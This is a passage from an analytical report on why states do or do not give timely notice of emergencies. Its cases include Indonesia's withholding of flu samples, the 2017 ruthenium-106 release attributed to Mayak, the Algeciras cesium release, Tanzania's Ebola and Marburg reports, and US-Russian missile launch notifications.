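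The United States told WHO's assembly in May 2007 that the revised regulations required every country to share virus samples promptly and "without preconditions". WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, took a similar view. In support of this reading, Fidler notes that the regulations exist to protect countries from the spread of disease, which is difficult without samples. When the assembly asked states in 2006 to follow the new rules early, it had urged them to share "relevant biological materials" on bird flu.

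Indonesia replied that the regulations require only "public health information". The text supports this reading. Article 6 lists laboratory results, case counts and other facts, but no samples. Article 46 covers "biological substances" separately, and states need only facilitate their transport, subject to national law. An earlier draft had required states to provide "information, materials and samples" when they suspected a deliberate release, so the negotiators had considered a duty to share samples and chose to leave it out. The 2006 resolution also listed information and biological materials separately, and it called for voluntary compliance.

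Fidler does not choose between the two readings, but Indonesia's seems stronger. The drafters knew that countries sometimes withheld samples, and they could easily have added the word "samples". So a country that tests its own patients and sends WHO accurate results can probably meet its duty to notify without sharing any virus samples, though other countries then have to trust its laboratories.

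### What Indonesia won

The dispute changed what governments were willing to discuss. In January 2007, WHO's board backed a draft resolution against selling flu viruses or attaching conditions that might slow sharing. In the resolution the full assembly adopted in May, governments still called for timely sharing, but they mostly asked WHO to find ways to share the benefits, including a vaccine stockpile and new terms for the use of viruses. They also recognized states' sovereign rights over their biological resources. Fidler concludes that other countries learned from the bargain that withholding samples could work.

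*Justice in Global Pandemic Influenza Preparedness* (Krishnamurthy and Herder, 2013) credits Indonesia's refusal with starting the negotiations that produced the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO's members adopted on 24 May 2011. The Framework asks states to quickly and systematically share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. In return, companies that use WHO's flu surveillance network pay WHO a combined $28 million a year at present, according to WHO's *Influenza* (2024). Most of this money helps countries with weak laboratories and health systems prepare for a pandemic.

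Companies, universities and other outside bodies that receive the viruses must also sign a contract with WHO. The standard text of the contract, which WHO published in 2011, requires makers of vaccines or antiviral drugs to accept at least two of these six commitments:

- donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine to WHO as they produce it
- reserve at least 10% of it for WHO at affordable prices
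- donate an agreed number of antiviral treatments
- reserve an agreed number of antiviral treatments at affordable prices
- license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
- license it without royalties

The 10% is negotiable between 5% and 20%, so a company could reserve 5% of its vaccine for WHO to buy, license its technology for a fee and donate nothing. Still, *A roadmap to equity in pandemic preparedness, prevention and response* points out that the contracts are legally binding, although the framework is not. WHO distributes the benefits according to need, so Indonesia has no special claim to a vaccine made from an Indonesian virus.

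According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, WHO has signed more than 100 of these contracts and collected $350 million from companies. The contracts secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. That is much more than Indonesia could count on in 2007, but far too little for all the countries that cannot make their own vaccine. WHO's regional partner PAHO has since made a separate agreement with a manufacturer to reserve pandemic flu vaccine for Latin America and the Caribbean.

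An expert review after five years called the framework an "essential instrument", according to *Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing*. But there has been no flu pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether companies would deliver on time, or whether the governments where they have their factories would let the doses leave. WHO's figures measure what companies have promised, not whether countries now send samples faster.

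The framework also has a gap, because its definition of biological materials does not include genetic sequences, according to *Navigating the policy landscape*. When Chinese scientists published the sequences of a new bird flu, H7N9, in 2013, laboratories used them to make and test candidate vaccine viruses within a few weeks, according to *GISAID*. A company that works from sequences may need neither a sample nor a contract. A 2019 amendment extended the contract requirement to some indirect uses of shared viruses, according to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework* (2022), but it did not bring sequences in general under the framework.

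### Why states attach conditions

Indonesia's behavior is an example of conditional compliance, which means keeping a duty only if others give something in return. The duty was probably a custom rather than a legal obligation, but the incentive is the same either way. The country that sends the sample bears the burden, while most of the benefit goes to countries that can make or buy the vaccine.

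Suppose a country that sends a sample gives up 1 unit of value in effort and bargaining power and gains 0.5 units from better surveillance, while other countries gain 100. The country keeps the sample, although the world as a whole would be much better off if it shared it. A guaranteed supply of vaccine worth 2 units would change its decision and use only a small part of the other countries' gain.

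Withholding gives a country leverage only while others cannot get the virus elsewhere. In the example, they would give up almost 100 to get the sample if there were no other source. If there is a 90% chance that the same virus will soon turn up in another country, they lose only about 10 on average by refusing the deal, plus whatever they lose by waiting. Something similar happened in 2016, when Brazil's laws on genetic resources held up access to Zika samples. According to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*, the negotiations became pointless once the virus reached Puerto Rico, where American researchers could collect it themselves. Indonesia was in a stronger position because its patients were the main source of the strains that scientists most wanted to study.

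Case reports are much harder to bargain with than samples. A government that offered to report an outbreak in exchange for concessions would reveal the outbreak by making the offer, and its trading partners could close their borders at once. A warning of a nuclear accident also loses most of its value within hours, which leaves little time to negotiate. Governments are therefore more likely to set conditions on compliance when they must hand over something that stays valuable after the first warning, such as a sample or detailed technical data.

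### The pandemic agreement and its missing annex

The 2011 framework covers only flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and the same grievance has arisen over other diseases. People in the Democratic Republic of the Congo took part in the trial that led to the approval of two Ebola drugs. The medical charity Doctors Without Borders (MSF, 2026) reports that WHO and the countries that needed one of the drugs, Inmazeb, could not obtain it until September 2025, when the manufacturer agreed to donate 500 treatments.

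WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 that is meant to extend the exchange to other dangerous pathogens. Article 12 requires states to share samples and genetic sequences rapidly and to share the resulting benefits "on an equal footing". But governments left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, and the agreement cannot operate without it. They missed their May 2026 target for the annex and gave themselves another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*).

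The main dispute is over when a user of the samples or data should take on obligations. African governments want countries or regional bodies to keep control of both. A manufacturer would have to sign an access agreement with them and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using either. The European Union prefers to work through existing laboratories and databases, with different terms for different users. It argues that contracts covering even early research would slow science, burden small companies and encourage people to get their data elsewhere.

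If users can take the data first and negotiate later, the countries that supplied it lose their leverage, as Indonesia did before 2007. But if a country can withhold a new virus until every contract is in place, the delay could cause more deaths than the benefits prevent. Standard contracts signed before an outbreak would reduce both problems, as they do for influenza.

Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, questions whether access is the right place to enforce the bargain. Companies can often find another source, and it may be impractical to prove which sample or sequence led to a product. Love, who works for the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, proposes that governments instead impose the obligations when they authorize a vaccine or drug for sale. A company can avoid a particular sample more easily than a large market. The proposal's weakness is that it depends on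 governments with large markets taking part, and the United States has left WHO.

By September 2026, negotiators were reporting some convergence but no consensus (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). They had not even settled whether the annex should cover influenza. When talks resumed on 2 November, Pakistan's delegate said countries would share quickly "when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). That round also ended without a finished text, and governments now aim to complete the annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Until they do, a country that withholds samples of a new coronavirus can make the same legal argument Indonesia made in 2007.

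## Independent detection and whether it is what forces disclosure

A government that expects outsiders to discover an emergency has less to gain from hiding it. Dobrynin argued this to the Politburo over Chernobyl, and the threshold model of reporting gives the same result. If exposure forces disclosure, governments should admit an emergency soon after others detect it. Spain did so in 1998, after its neighbors measured radioactive cesium, but Russia has never admitted to being the source of a radioactive cloud that crossed Europe in 2017. Tanzania denied two suspected outbreaks that WHO had heard about from other sources, and later confirmed one of them.

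### How foreign instruments find a release

European governments began setting up radiation monitoring networks in the early 1960s and strengthened them after Chernobyl. Automatic gauges measure radiation continuously but miss very small amounts. Filter stations are far more sensitive but much slower. They pump air through a filter, usually for a week, and a laboratory analyzes what the filter has caught. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) puts the detection limit of such laboratories at 0.1 to 10 microbecquerels per cubic meter. At the lower limit, one atom of the measured substance decays in each cubic meter of air about every four months.

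Laboratories in 22 countries exchange their findings through the Ring of Five, an informal network that scientists from five northern European countries founded in the mid-1980s. The organization that monitors for nuclear tests also has filter stations around the world.

An air filter shows that radioactive material passed by, but not where it came from or exactly when. IRSN (2018), France's radiation safety institute, gives an example of two filters that each catch 100 becquerels during one contaminated day. If staff remove one after that day and the other after a week, the first gives an average of 42 millibecquerels per cubic meter and the second 5.9, because the second average includes six days of clean air.

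Scientists locate a source by combining many readings with a computer model of the winds. Suppose the model shows that one unit released at site A would produce readings of 4, 2 and 0 at three stations, while one unit released at site B would produce 1, 2 and 3. The actual readings are 8, 4 and 0. Two units released at A would produce exactly these readings. Site B is ruled out because a release there large enough to produce the 8 would also have produced a reading of 24 at the third station, where the actual reading was 0.

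IRSN did this for 720 possible sites, using 368 measurements from 161 stations. For each site it calculated the release σ that minimized

*J*(σ) = ‖μ − *H*σ‖² + λ²‖σ‖²

Here μ is the set of actual readings, and *H* gives the readings that the wind model predicts for each unit released. The first term measures how poorly a release from a given site fits the readings. The second penalizes large releases so that a few odd readings don't lead to a huge estimate, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. IRSN then compared how well the 720 sites fit the readings.

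### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

Ruthenium-106 is a product of nuclear fission that does not occur in nature. In autumn 2017, stations in 31 European countries detected it. The highest reading, 176 millibecquerels per cubic meter, came from Zimnicea in southern Romania on 30 September. That level was harmless. By IRSN's dose figures, an adult breathing that air for three days would receive less than a thousandth of the annual dose limit for the public.

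| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 September 2017 | Most of the ruthenium escapes, according to later modeling |
| 2 October | A laboratory in Milan alerts the Ring of Five, and Czech, Austrian and Norwegian laboratories report detections the same day |
| 7 October | The IAEA asks 43 states for data and possible sources |
| 9 October | Regional authorities in the Urals rule out a release there |
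| 9 November | IRSN publishes its findings on the likely origin |
| 20 November | Russia's weather service reports "extremely high pollution" near Mayak, the complex where the Kyshtym tank exploded in 1957 |
| 21–22 November | Rosatom, the state company that owns Mayak, denies any incident |
| 8 December | A Russian commission clears Mayak and suggests that a satellite burned up |
| April 2018 | An international commission set up by a Russian institute meets for the second and last time without agreeing on a source |

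IRSN's calculations pointed to the area between the Volga and the Urals. For sites there, more than 40% of the simulated readings were within a factor of two of the real ones, compared with about 30% at the border between Russia and Ukraine and less than 20% toward western Europe. Even for the best sites, many simulated readings were off by more than that. *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release* traced the winds back from Hungary and reached the same area. A later analysis, *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium*, found that Mayak fitted the observations better than the other nuclear plants in the southern Urals. It estimated the release at about 250 terabecquerels, or a few grams of ruthenium.

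The composition of the cloud narrowed the possible causes. A damaged reactor would have released iodine and cesium as well as ruthenium, and medical sources are thousands of times too weak. A plant that reprocesses used fuel can release ruthenium alone, because heat turns it into a gas that passes through ordinary filters. The ratio of two ruthenium isotopes suggested that the fuel had left its reactor only about two years earlier, whereas French plants wait seven to ten years before reprocessing. Masson and colleagues note that Mayak had an order for a powerful cerium source for an Italian physics experiment and canceled it shortly after the release. They add that making the source would have required unusually fresh fuel. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, matched the ruthenium on a filter from Vienna to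 fuel from a Russian-designed civilian power reactor, which makes a link to weapons production unlikely.

Russian officials offered several counterarguments. Rafael Arutyunyan, of the institute that set up the international commission, told Nuclear Engineering International that a release from Mayak would have left concentrations "hundreds of thousands of times the norm" in the surrounding soil. The soil evidence is weak. A French campaign group took eight samples around Mayak, none closer than about 16 kilometers, and only one contained an abnormal amount of ruthenium. But scientists know little about how the gas settles near its source, and eight samples could easily miss the contaminated strip.

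The satellite theory is much less plausible. An object burning up on re-entry would have left more ruthenium at high altitude, but Austria's mountain station at Sonnblick measured far less than the nearest low-lying one. The cloud also contained traces of an isotope with a half-life of 39 days, which would have decayed long before an aging satellite came down.

Parts of the Russian state also contradicted each other. *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017) reports that the weather service found ruthenium at 986 times the usual background, which supported the foreign scientists. The multiple means little, though, because the substance is normally absent. TASS reported that Russia's nuclear regulator inspected Mayak about a month after the release and found no violations that could explain it. In December, according to Kudrik, a senior Mayak official moved slightly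 toward admitting that the ruthenium could have come from the plant, while Rosatom continued to deny it.

No formal consequence followed. Members of the European Parliament (2017) complained that no country had notified the IAEA as the Early Notification Convention required, and that neither the IAEA nor Europe's atomic energy community had taken any public action. ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, states in *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106* that the regulators asked Russia about taking measurements at the site and received no positive answer. They could only express regret and maintain their view of where the release had occurred. There is no public record of any state opening a dispute under the convention.

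Russia may not have broken the convention, since its trigger for notification is loose and the levels abroad were harmless. But plant staff who had just lost 250 terabecquerels of ruthenium could not have known where the wind would carry it or rain would bring it down. Russia had also promptly disclosed the Tomsk-7 explosion, which released only about one five-hundredth as much ruthenium.

### Algeciras: a government that learned from its neighbors

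In the early hours of 30 May 1998, a furnace at the Acerinox steel mill near Algeciras, in southern Spain, melted a cesium source that had arrived in scrap metal. On 9 June the Swiss government announced that its monitors had detected radiation up to 1,000 times the background level and that it did not know where it came from (Vogt, Pobanz and colleagues, 1999, *ARAC Modeling of the Algeciras, Spain Steel Mill CS-137 Release*). Spain disclosed the accident on 12 June.

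Juan Manuel Kindelán, the head of Spain's nuclear regulator, told the Congreso de los Diputados (1998), the lower house of parliament, that the company had suspected a problem since 2 June but wanted to confirm it before calling the authorities on 9 June. (Vogt and colleagues date the call to 10 June.) He said inspectors then spent two days confirming the contamination. Early on 12 June, the regulator was preparing to release verified information when it heard about the readings in France and Italy and informed everyone. By this account, internal delay was seven days and disclosure delay about three.

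Kindelán had an obvious interest in saying that the announcement was coming anyway. But the regulator sent inspectors on the day the company called, before it knew of the foreign readings. Those readings probably affected how widely and quickly Spain shared the news more than whether it did so.

Spain's own monitoring also detected little of the accident. The wind had carried the cesium out over the Mediterranean, and the amounts were too small for automatic gauges anywhere in Europe to detect. Only one Spanish filter station, at Palomares on the southeast coast, later showed a slight excess. Foreign detection can therefore help an honest government understand its own accident, as well as expose a government that is hiding one. Without the readings from France and Italy, the regulator might have treated the accident as a problem inside one factory.

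The consequences of admitting a release can explain why Spain and Russia responded so differently. The chance of detection cannot explain it, because foreign laboratories had detected both releases and the levels abroad were harmless in both cases. Spain could blame foreign scrap and a private company, and its authorities later worked with industry and trade unions on a voluntary *Spanish Protocol for Collaboration on the Radiation Monitoring of Metal Materials* (1999). An admission by Russia would have implicated a state company that sells reactors abroad, and the site involved had a long history of secrecy.

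Russia could also keep denying because nobody had proved exactly where the ruthenium came from. In the starting example of the threshold model, a state loses 8 if it reports and 15, including the penalty, if it is caught concealing. If continued denial halves the foreign reaction and avoids the penalty, a state that is detected loses only 5, so it loses less by denying than by reporting even when detection is certain.

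### Rumors of disease

Outsiders usually learn of an outbreak from people inside the country, because instruments abroad cannot detect it from a distance. ProMED, an alert service run by the International Society for Infectious Diseases, circulates press reports and messages from readers, with comments by specialists. The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), a Canadian government system, uses software to search news in several languages, and analysts check the results. WHO draws on both and scans public sources itself.

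WHO has long estimated that more than 60% of its first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources. The figure shows how much WHO depends on these sources, but it does not measure concealment, because a local newspaper can report a strange illness while an honest ministry is still waiting for test results.

WHO's *Cases of Undiagnosed Febrile Illness* (2019) explains that Article 9 of the International Health Regulations lets WHO use reports other than official notifications but requires it to assess them by established epidemiological principles. WHO then asks the government to verify the report, as it did in September 2019 about a rumor from Tanzania and again after finding the Wuhan notices online in December 2019.

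### Tanzania in 2019 and 2025

On 10 September 2019, WHO learned from unofficial reports that a person with suspected Ebola had died in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania's largest city, and that the authorities had quarantined the person's contacts. It immediately sent a verification request, according to a WHO notice reposted by Global & Disaster Medicine in *The WHO is getting nervous about Ebola in Tanzania*. ProMED (2019) asked its readers for information. The reports were alarming because the neighboring Democratic Republic of the Congo was in the middle of an Ebola epidemic that had killed more than 2,000 people.

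Tanzania formally told WHO on 14 September that it had no Ebola, but did not say what had made the patients ill, according to WHO Africa's *Tanzanian authorities inform WHO they have no cases of Ebola* (2019). Unless it had sent an earlier acknowledgement, this reply was about three days late. WHO said in its public notice of 21 September that Tanzania had not shared clinical details or laboratory results. Such a public rebuke is very rare, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Concerns raised about possible Ebola cases in Tanzania* points out.

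Three days after the rebuke, WHO still lacked the information it needed despite several requests, according to UN News' *Tanzania urged to provide more information on suspected Ebola case*. International SOS's *WHO investigating cases of an unknown illness* (2019), an advisory for travelers, contained nothing new as of 2 October. Tanzania's denial may well have been true, since no Ebola outbreak became apparent, but the regulations required more than a denial. If the patients had tested negative, sending the results would have done Tanzania almost no harm and reassured its neighbors. Withholding them prolonged the suspicion, which is harmful in itself in the model of Laxminarayan and Malani.

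In January 2025 Tanzania changed its account within a week. WHO received credible information on 10 January about suspected cases of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, in the northwestern region of Kagera. It told member states on 13 January, according to ReliefWeb's *Tanzania* (2025), and the next day publicly reported nine suspected cases, eight of them fatal. Tanzanian officials disputed the report hours later, according to Arise News' *Tanzania Confirms First Case of Marburg Virus After Initial Denial*. Radar Africa's *Tanzania says no evidence of marburg outbreak after suspected deaths* (2025) reports that the health minister, Jenista Mhagama, then said all tests up to 15 January had been negative. On 20 January President Samia Suluhu Hassan, alongside WHO's director-general, announced one confirmed case.

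The minister's statement may have been accurate on the day, and a later positive test would have changed the government's position without pressure from abroad, so publicity did not necessarily force the admission. WHO's announcement still probably made it harder to stop testing or to keep a positive result quiet. WHO also went public faster than in 2019, four days after it received the information instead of eleven.

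### What detection leaves out

Detection may reveal that something has happened without revealing what or where. In June 2020, Sweden and Finland measured traces of several radioactive substances, including ruthenium-106 at less than a hundred-thousandth of the 2017 peak. According to IAEA's *Ruthenium and Cesium detections in Europe* (2020), every state that replied to the agency said it had found no event on its territory that could explain the traces. The size of a release may be uncertain even when its location is known. The American laboratory that modeled the Algeciras release first estimated it at 110 curies and later at 50, while Spain's own estimate ranged from 8 to 80 curies.

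Detection also comes late. The Milan laboratory issued its alert about six days after the main ruthenium release, and IRSN published the likely origin more than five weeks after that. The Swiss announcement came ten days after the cesium melted. Larger releases set off alarms sooner, but the alarm at Forsmark still came two days after the Chernobyl explosion. A government can use such a warning to test milk, but not to keep people indoors before the cloud arrives. So even a perfect monitoring network would be a poor substitute for prompt notice from the state where the accident happened.

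Some emergencies leave nothing for outsiders to find. A reactor may come close to melting down without releasing radioactive material, or a laboratory worker may catch a dangerous virus and recover without infecting anyone else. Other countries with similar reactors or laboratories would want to know, but the state involved has little reason to fear discovery if it doesn't tell them.

The state where the emergency happens can also interfere with detection. Four Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data after the Nyonoksa explosion in 2019. Disease reports are easier to suppress because they depend on people the government can punish, as Wuhan's police punished doctors and others who passed on warnings. A government has less control over filter stations in other countries, which may be why nuclear releases seem harder to hide than outbreaks.

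Finally, governments that detect an accident may keep quiet to protect their sensors, their sources or their relations with the country responsible. The United States knew about Kyshtym for years without announcing it. Raw data from the test ban organization's stations are confidential, and outside researchers must sign an agreement to see them. Suppose a state thinks there is a 70% chance that foreigners will detect its accident, and a 70% chance that they will announce it if they do. The chance of public exposure is then 49%, just below the 53% at which the government in the earlier example would report.

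## Missile launch notices that continued through hostility

Satellites and radar can detect a long-range missile launch within minutes, so a government has almost no chance of hiding one. But these sensors can't immediately show whether the missile is a test or the start of an attack. In 1988 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to notify each other before such launches. Russia and the United States have apparently kept doing so through the war in Ukraine and the expiry of their last nuclear arms treaty.

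### The 1988 agreement and its message centers

The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* describes gaps in earlier agreements. The 1971 accidents agreement required advance notice only of launches that would go beyond the launching country's territory toward the other country. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea required warnings to ships and aircraft, but did not require the countries to specify that the danger was a missile. The 1988 agreement covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile.

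The sender must give the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours ahead, but it can withhold much of the detail. For a submarine launch, it need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which hides the submarine's position. It chooses how large an impact area to declare and does not have to name the missile. A notice remains valid for four days, so the sender does not have to send a new one after a short delay or explain a canceled launch.

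The two governments had drafted similar rules as part of the START arms treaty, but in May 1988 Washington proposed a separate agreement. The agreement has no expiry date, and a party must give 12 months' written notice to end it. The launch notices therefore did not depend on any arms treaty surviving.

The messages travel between two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the governments agreed to set up in 1987. The American center is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defense ministry. The day before a missile test, Russian staff can fill in the date and coordinates in an agreed format and send the notice without asking a minister to telephone anyone. In Washington, staff on duty around the clock translate it immediately and forward it to the relevant agencies. When the missile is launched, the crews watching for an attack can match it to the notice. According to Gottemoeller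 and Zhukov, staff also test the line every two hours.

Forwarding a notice within the receiving government matters as much as sending it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia's foreign ministry, but the notice never reached the crews of Russia's warning system. President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Norway had followed the required procedure, but the Russian government had failed to pass the notice on. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the notice would have reached the right people had it gone through the risk reduction center, which belongs to the ministry that needed it.

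In 2000 the two governments agreed to a more ambitious plan, but it failed. Americans and Russians were to work side by side at a joint center in Moscow and share data from their warning systems, but the center never opened. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper et al., 2026) attributes this to disputes over missile defense, funding, liability and tax. The 1988 agreement required much less and had no reported disruptions.

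### The test of 2023

On 21 February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, the treaty that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia promised at the time to keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. But on 29 March, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said, "There won't be notifications at all", according to Interfax's *All forms of New START notifications, including test launch warnings, suspended*. The Associated Press's *Russia to Keep Missile Test Notices Under Cold War-era Deal* (2023) reported that he said a day later that launch notices would continue.

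The reversal may have been smaller than it looked. Ryabkov had been answering a question about New START, and part of his answer referred to work "under the treaty", so he may have forgotten the older agreement. But Isachenkov reported for the Associated Press that Ryabkov would not say whether the 1988 agreement covered every test that New START had covered.

The United States kept sending New START notices for a few months, hoping Russia would resume its own. The United States then stopped most of them, according to Reuters' *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (2023).

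| Information | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Twice-yearly figures on nuclear forces | Stopped in early 2023 | Stopped in March 2023 |
| Notices of where missiles and launchers were, and their status | Stopped in early 2023 | Stopped on 1 June 2023 |
| Flight data from missile tests | Stopped in early 2023 | Stopped on 1 June 2023 |
| Launch notices under the 1988 agreement | Continued | Continued |

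The notices that ended had been just as routine as the launch notices that continued. In 2022 the United States sent 1,182 notices under New START and received 891, over the same line and in equally fixed formats. None of them admitted a fault. Russia still stopped sending them and made their return conditional on an end to American support for Ukraine, so being routine was evidently not enough to keep them going. Launch notices probably continued because they also benefit the sender. A notice that a missile has moved to another base mainly helps a rival count the sender's weapons, while a launch notice also protects the sender from a rival's mistake.

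Russia also used the channel before a real attack. On 21 November 2024 it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, after notifying the United States. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the warning had gone out automatically 30 minutes before the launch. He added that Russia was not obliged to send it because the Oreshnik was an intermediate-range missile, not an intercontinental one. On that reading, the 24-hour rule did not apply. Half an hour was enough to reassure American warning crews about a missile that can carry nuclear warheads, but it gave Ukraine little time to prepare if Washington passed the warning on.

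### After New START expired

*New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that New START expired on 5 February 2026 and that the United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing its limits informally. The 1988 agreement remained in force.

The best public evidence that the notices continued is an August 2026 statement by Russia's foreign ministry that it sends them to the United States on a reciprocal basis, reported in RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). The ministry had a motive to say so, because it was rejecting an American-led call for launch notices by saying the call was meant for other countries. But Washington would have known if the statement was false, and there is no public record that it objected.

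Russia also tested its new Sarmat intercontinental missile on 12 May, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), and announced the launch of a mobile one on 28 August, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Conducts Mobile ICBM Test* (2026). No American accusation that Russia failed to give notice of either test has become public. The notices are confidential, so nobody outside the two governments can check whether each launch had one.

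### China, India and Pakistan

Russia sought a launch agreement with China because most Chinese intercontinental missile tests fly north or northeast, toward Russian territory. The two countries signed one in 2009 and have extended it to December 2030. It covers missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometers, but only when they are launched in specified directions, such as north from China or southeast from Russia. It requires at least 24 hours' notice, as the 1988 agreement does, and a second message within 48 hours after the launch.

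Each side may now skip the advance notice for two launches a year, so a government can leave its most sensitive tests unannounced without breaking the agreement. This weakens the duty to notify, but it probably also makes the agreement easier to honor.

China has no such agreement with the United States. Alberque and colleagues suggest that China may fear helping American intelligence, since a rival can use a notice to decide when and where to point its sensors. China did notify Washington before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific on 25 September 2024, for the first time since 1980. After its next Pacific test, from a submarine on 6 July 2026, an American official said that the countries China told had received "only two hours' notice at best", while a Chinese diplomat replied that China had given advance notice and taken reasonable precautions, according to *US Criticizes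 China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026).

Both accounts can be true, because no agreement between the two countries specifies how much notice is enough. The 41 governments' *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) called that August for a standard of at least 24 hours. It did not bind or name China, and it contained no complaint about Russia, although Ukraine signed it.

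India and Pakistan also exchange lists of their nuclear facilities, with coordinates, every 1 January under a 1988 agreement not to attack them. They have done so each year since 1992, including in 2026, less than eight months after four days of fighting in May 2025. Each side has an interest in sending a complete list, since the agreement protects a site only if the other side knows where it is. A government with a secret facility may still prefer to leave it off, and its rival would struggle to prove the omission.

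India and Pakistan's record on missile tests is less impressive. A 2005 agreement requires at least 72 hours' notice before a five-day launch window opens, but officials on both sides told Alberque and colleagues that the other had failed to announce some tests. Some of the complaints concern missiles launched from submarines, which the agreement covers only if the submarine is on the surface, so the disputes may be partly about which launches require notice and not only about whether a side broke the agreement.

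### Why governments keep sending them

A launch notice does the sender little harm. It gives a rival some time to position ships and aircraft to watch the test, but reveals nothing embarrassing. In the threshold model of reporting, suppose the loss from disclosure, *c*, is 1 instead of 10, the sender receives no aid, and the penalty for concealment, *k*, is still 5. The government should send a notice if the chance of detection is above 1/6, or about 0.17, compared with 0.53 in the original example. For a long-range missile, the chance of detection is close to 1.

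The penalty is also larger than 5 if a rival might answer an unexplained launch with nuclear weapons. If *k* is 20, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 0.05. Governments take this danger seriously. When Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a special footing at the start of the 2022 invasion, the United States postponed an intercontinental missile test, even though it could have announced it in advance.

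China's practice may be looser because the risk of a launch being mistaken for an attack varies. A single missile heading for the open Pacific looks less like an attack on the United States than one flying toward a rival's territory, so China has less to gain from giving a full day's notice. Detection was as likely in 2026 as in 2024, but by the American account China still gave only a few hours' notice.

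Regular use keeps the line working and lets staff send a message without seeking new approval, but it does not guarantee that a government will keep sending notices. In 2008, Russia stopped its launch notices under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement among many states, partly because the United States was not sending its own. The United States began sending notices in 2010 to encourage Russia to resume. Launch notices between rivals seem to last when each side benefits from sending them as well as receiving them.

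### Why accident notices are different

An accident notice usually lacks that benefit. It also does the sender more harm than a launch notice does, and outsiders are less likely to discover an accident than a long-range launch.

The officers who plan a missile test know its date and target and can prepare the notice along with the launch, so there is almost no internal delay. Accidents are unplanned, and an agreed format for notices doesn't help when the facts are unknown or a frightened plant director doesn't report them.

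Exceptions that do little harm to launch notices would defeat a duty to report accidents. A country that tests many missiles can skip two notices a year and still announce most of its launches, but serious accidents are so rare that the same allowance would let it leave nearly all of them unreported.

The incentives to give routine and emergency notices are more alike when a rival might mistake an accident for an attack, as it might with a stray missile. Even then, practice with routine notices may not be enough to ensure an emergency warning. India had been required to notify Pakistan of ballistic missile tests for more than 16 years when it accidentally fired a cruise missile into the country in 2022, and it sent no prompt warning. Russia also kept sending Washington launch notices while it denied any part in the 2017 ruthenium release and withheld a full account of the 2019 explosion at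 Nyonoksa.

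## Three theories of why states comply, tested on the record

Russia kept sending launch notices after it stopped its New START notices, but it never admitted to the 2017 ruthenium release. Scholars of international law have three main explanations for why a state keeps one promise and breaks another. Some stress unclear rules and weak capacity, some stress the lack of a penalty, and some stress the state's wish to be trusted later.

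### Unclear rules and weak capacity

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally mean to keep their treaties. They concede that nobody can prove this, but give three reasons for it. Recalculating the national interest every time a rule applies would take too much effort, so officials usually follow the rule. A state also helps write its treaties and can refuse to sign one that harms it. Finally, officials feel bound by law, much as ordinary people do.

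On this view, which its critics named "managerial", few breaches are deliberate. Most happen because the text is ambiguous, because the state lacks the money, skill or control to carry it out, or because the required changes take time. Its proposed remedies are clearer rules, technical help and discussion.

Chayes and Chayes use missing reports as one example. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their yearly consumption. Experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without help. Chayes and Chayes add that governments often treat a missing report as a technical lapse, because reporting is not central to most treaties.

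In an emergency notification treaty, states promise each other only to report, and doing so can harm them far more than filing a consumption figure. The managerial view still predicts that a state will give notice promptly when the rule plainly covers the event and the responsible officials know the facts, so most delay should be internal. A capable government that knows it must report and keeps quiet counts against the theory. Chayes and Chayes accept that this happens, but think it is rare.

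### Shallow promises and missing penalties

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states mostly comply but doubt that this reveals much. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

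States also choose which commitments to make. Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently than they would without it. High compliance may only mean that governments avoid deep treaties.

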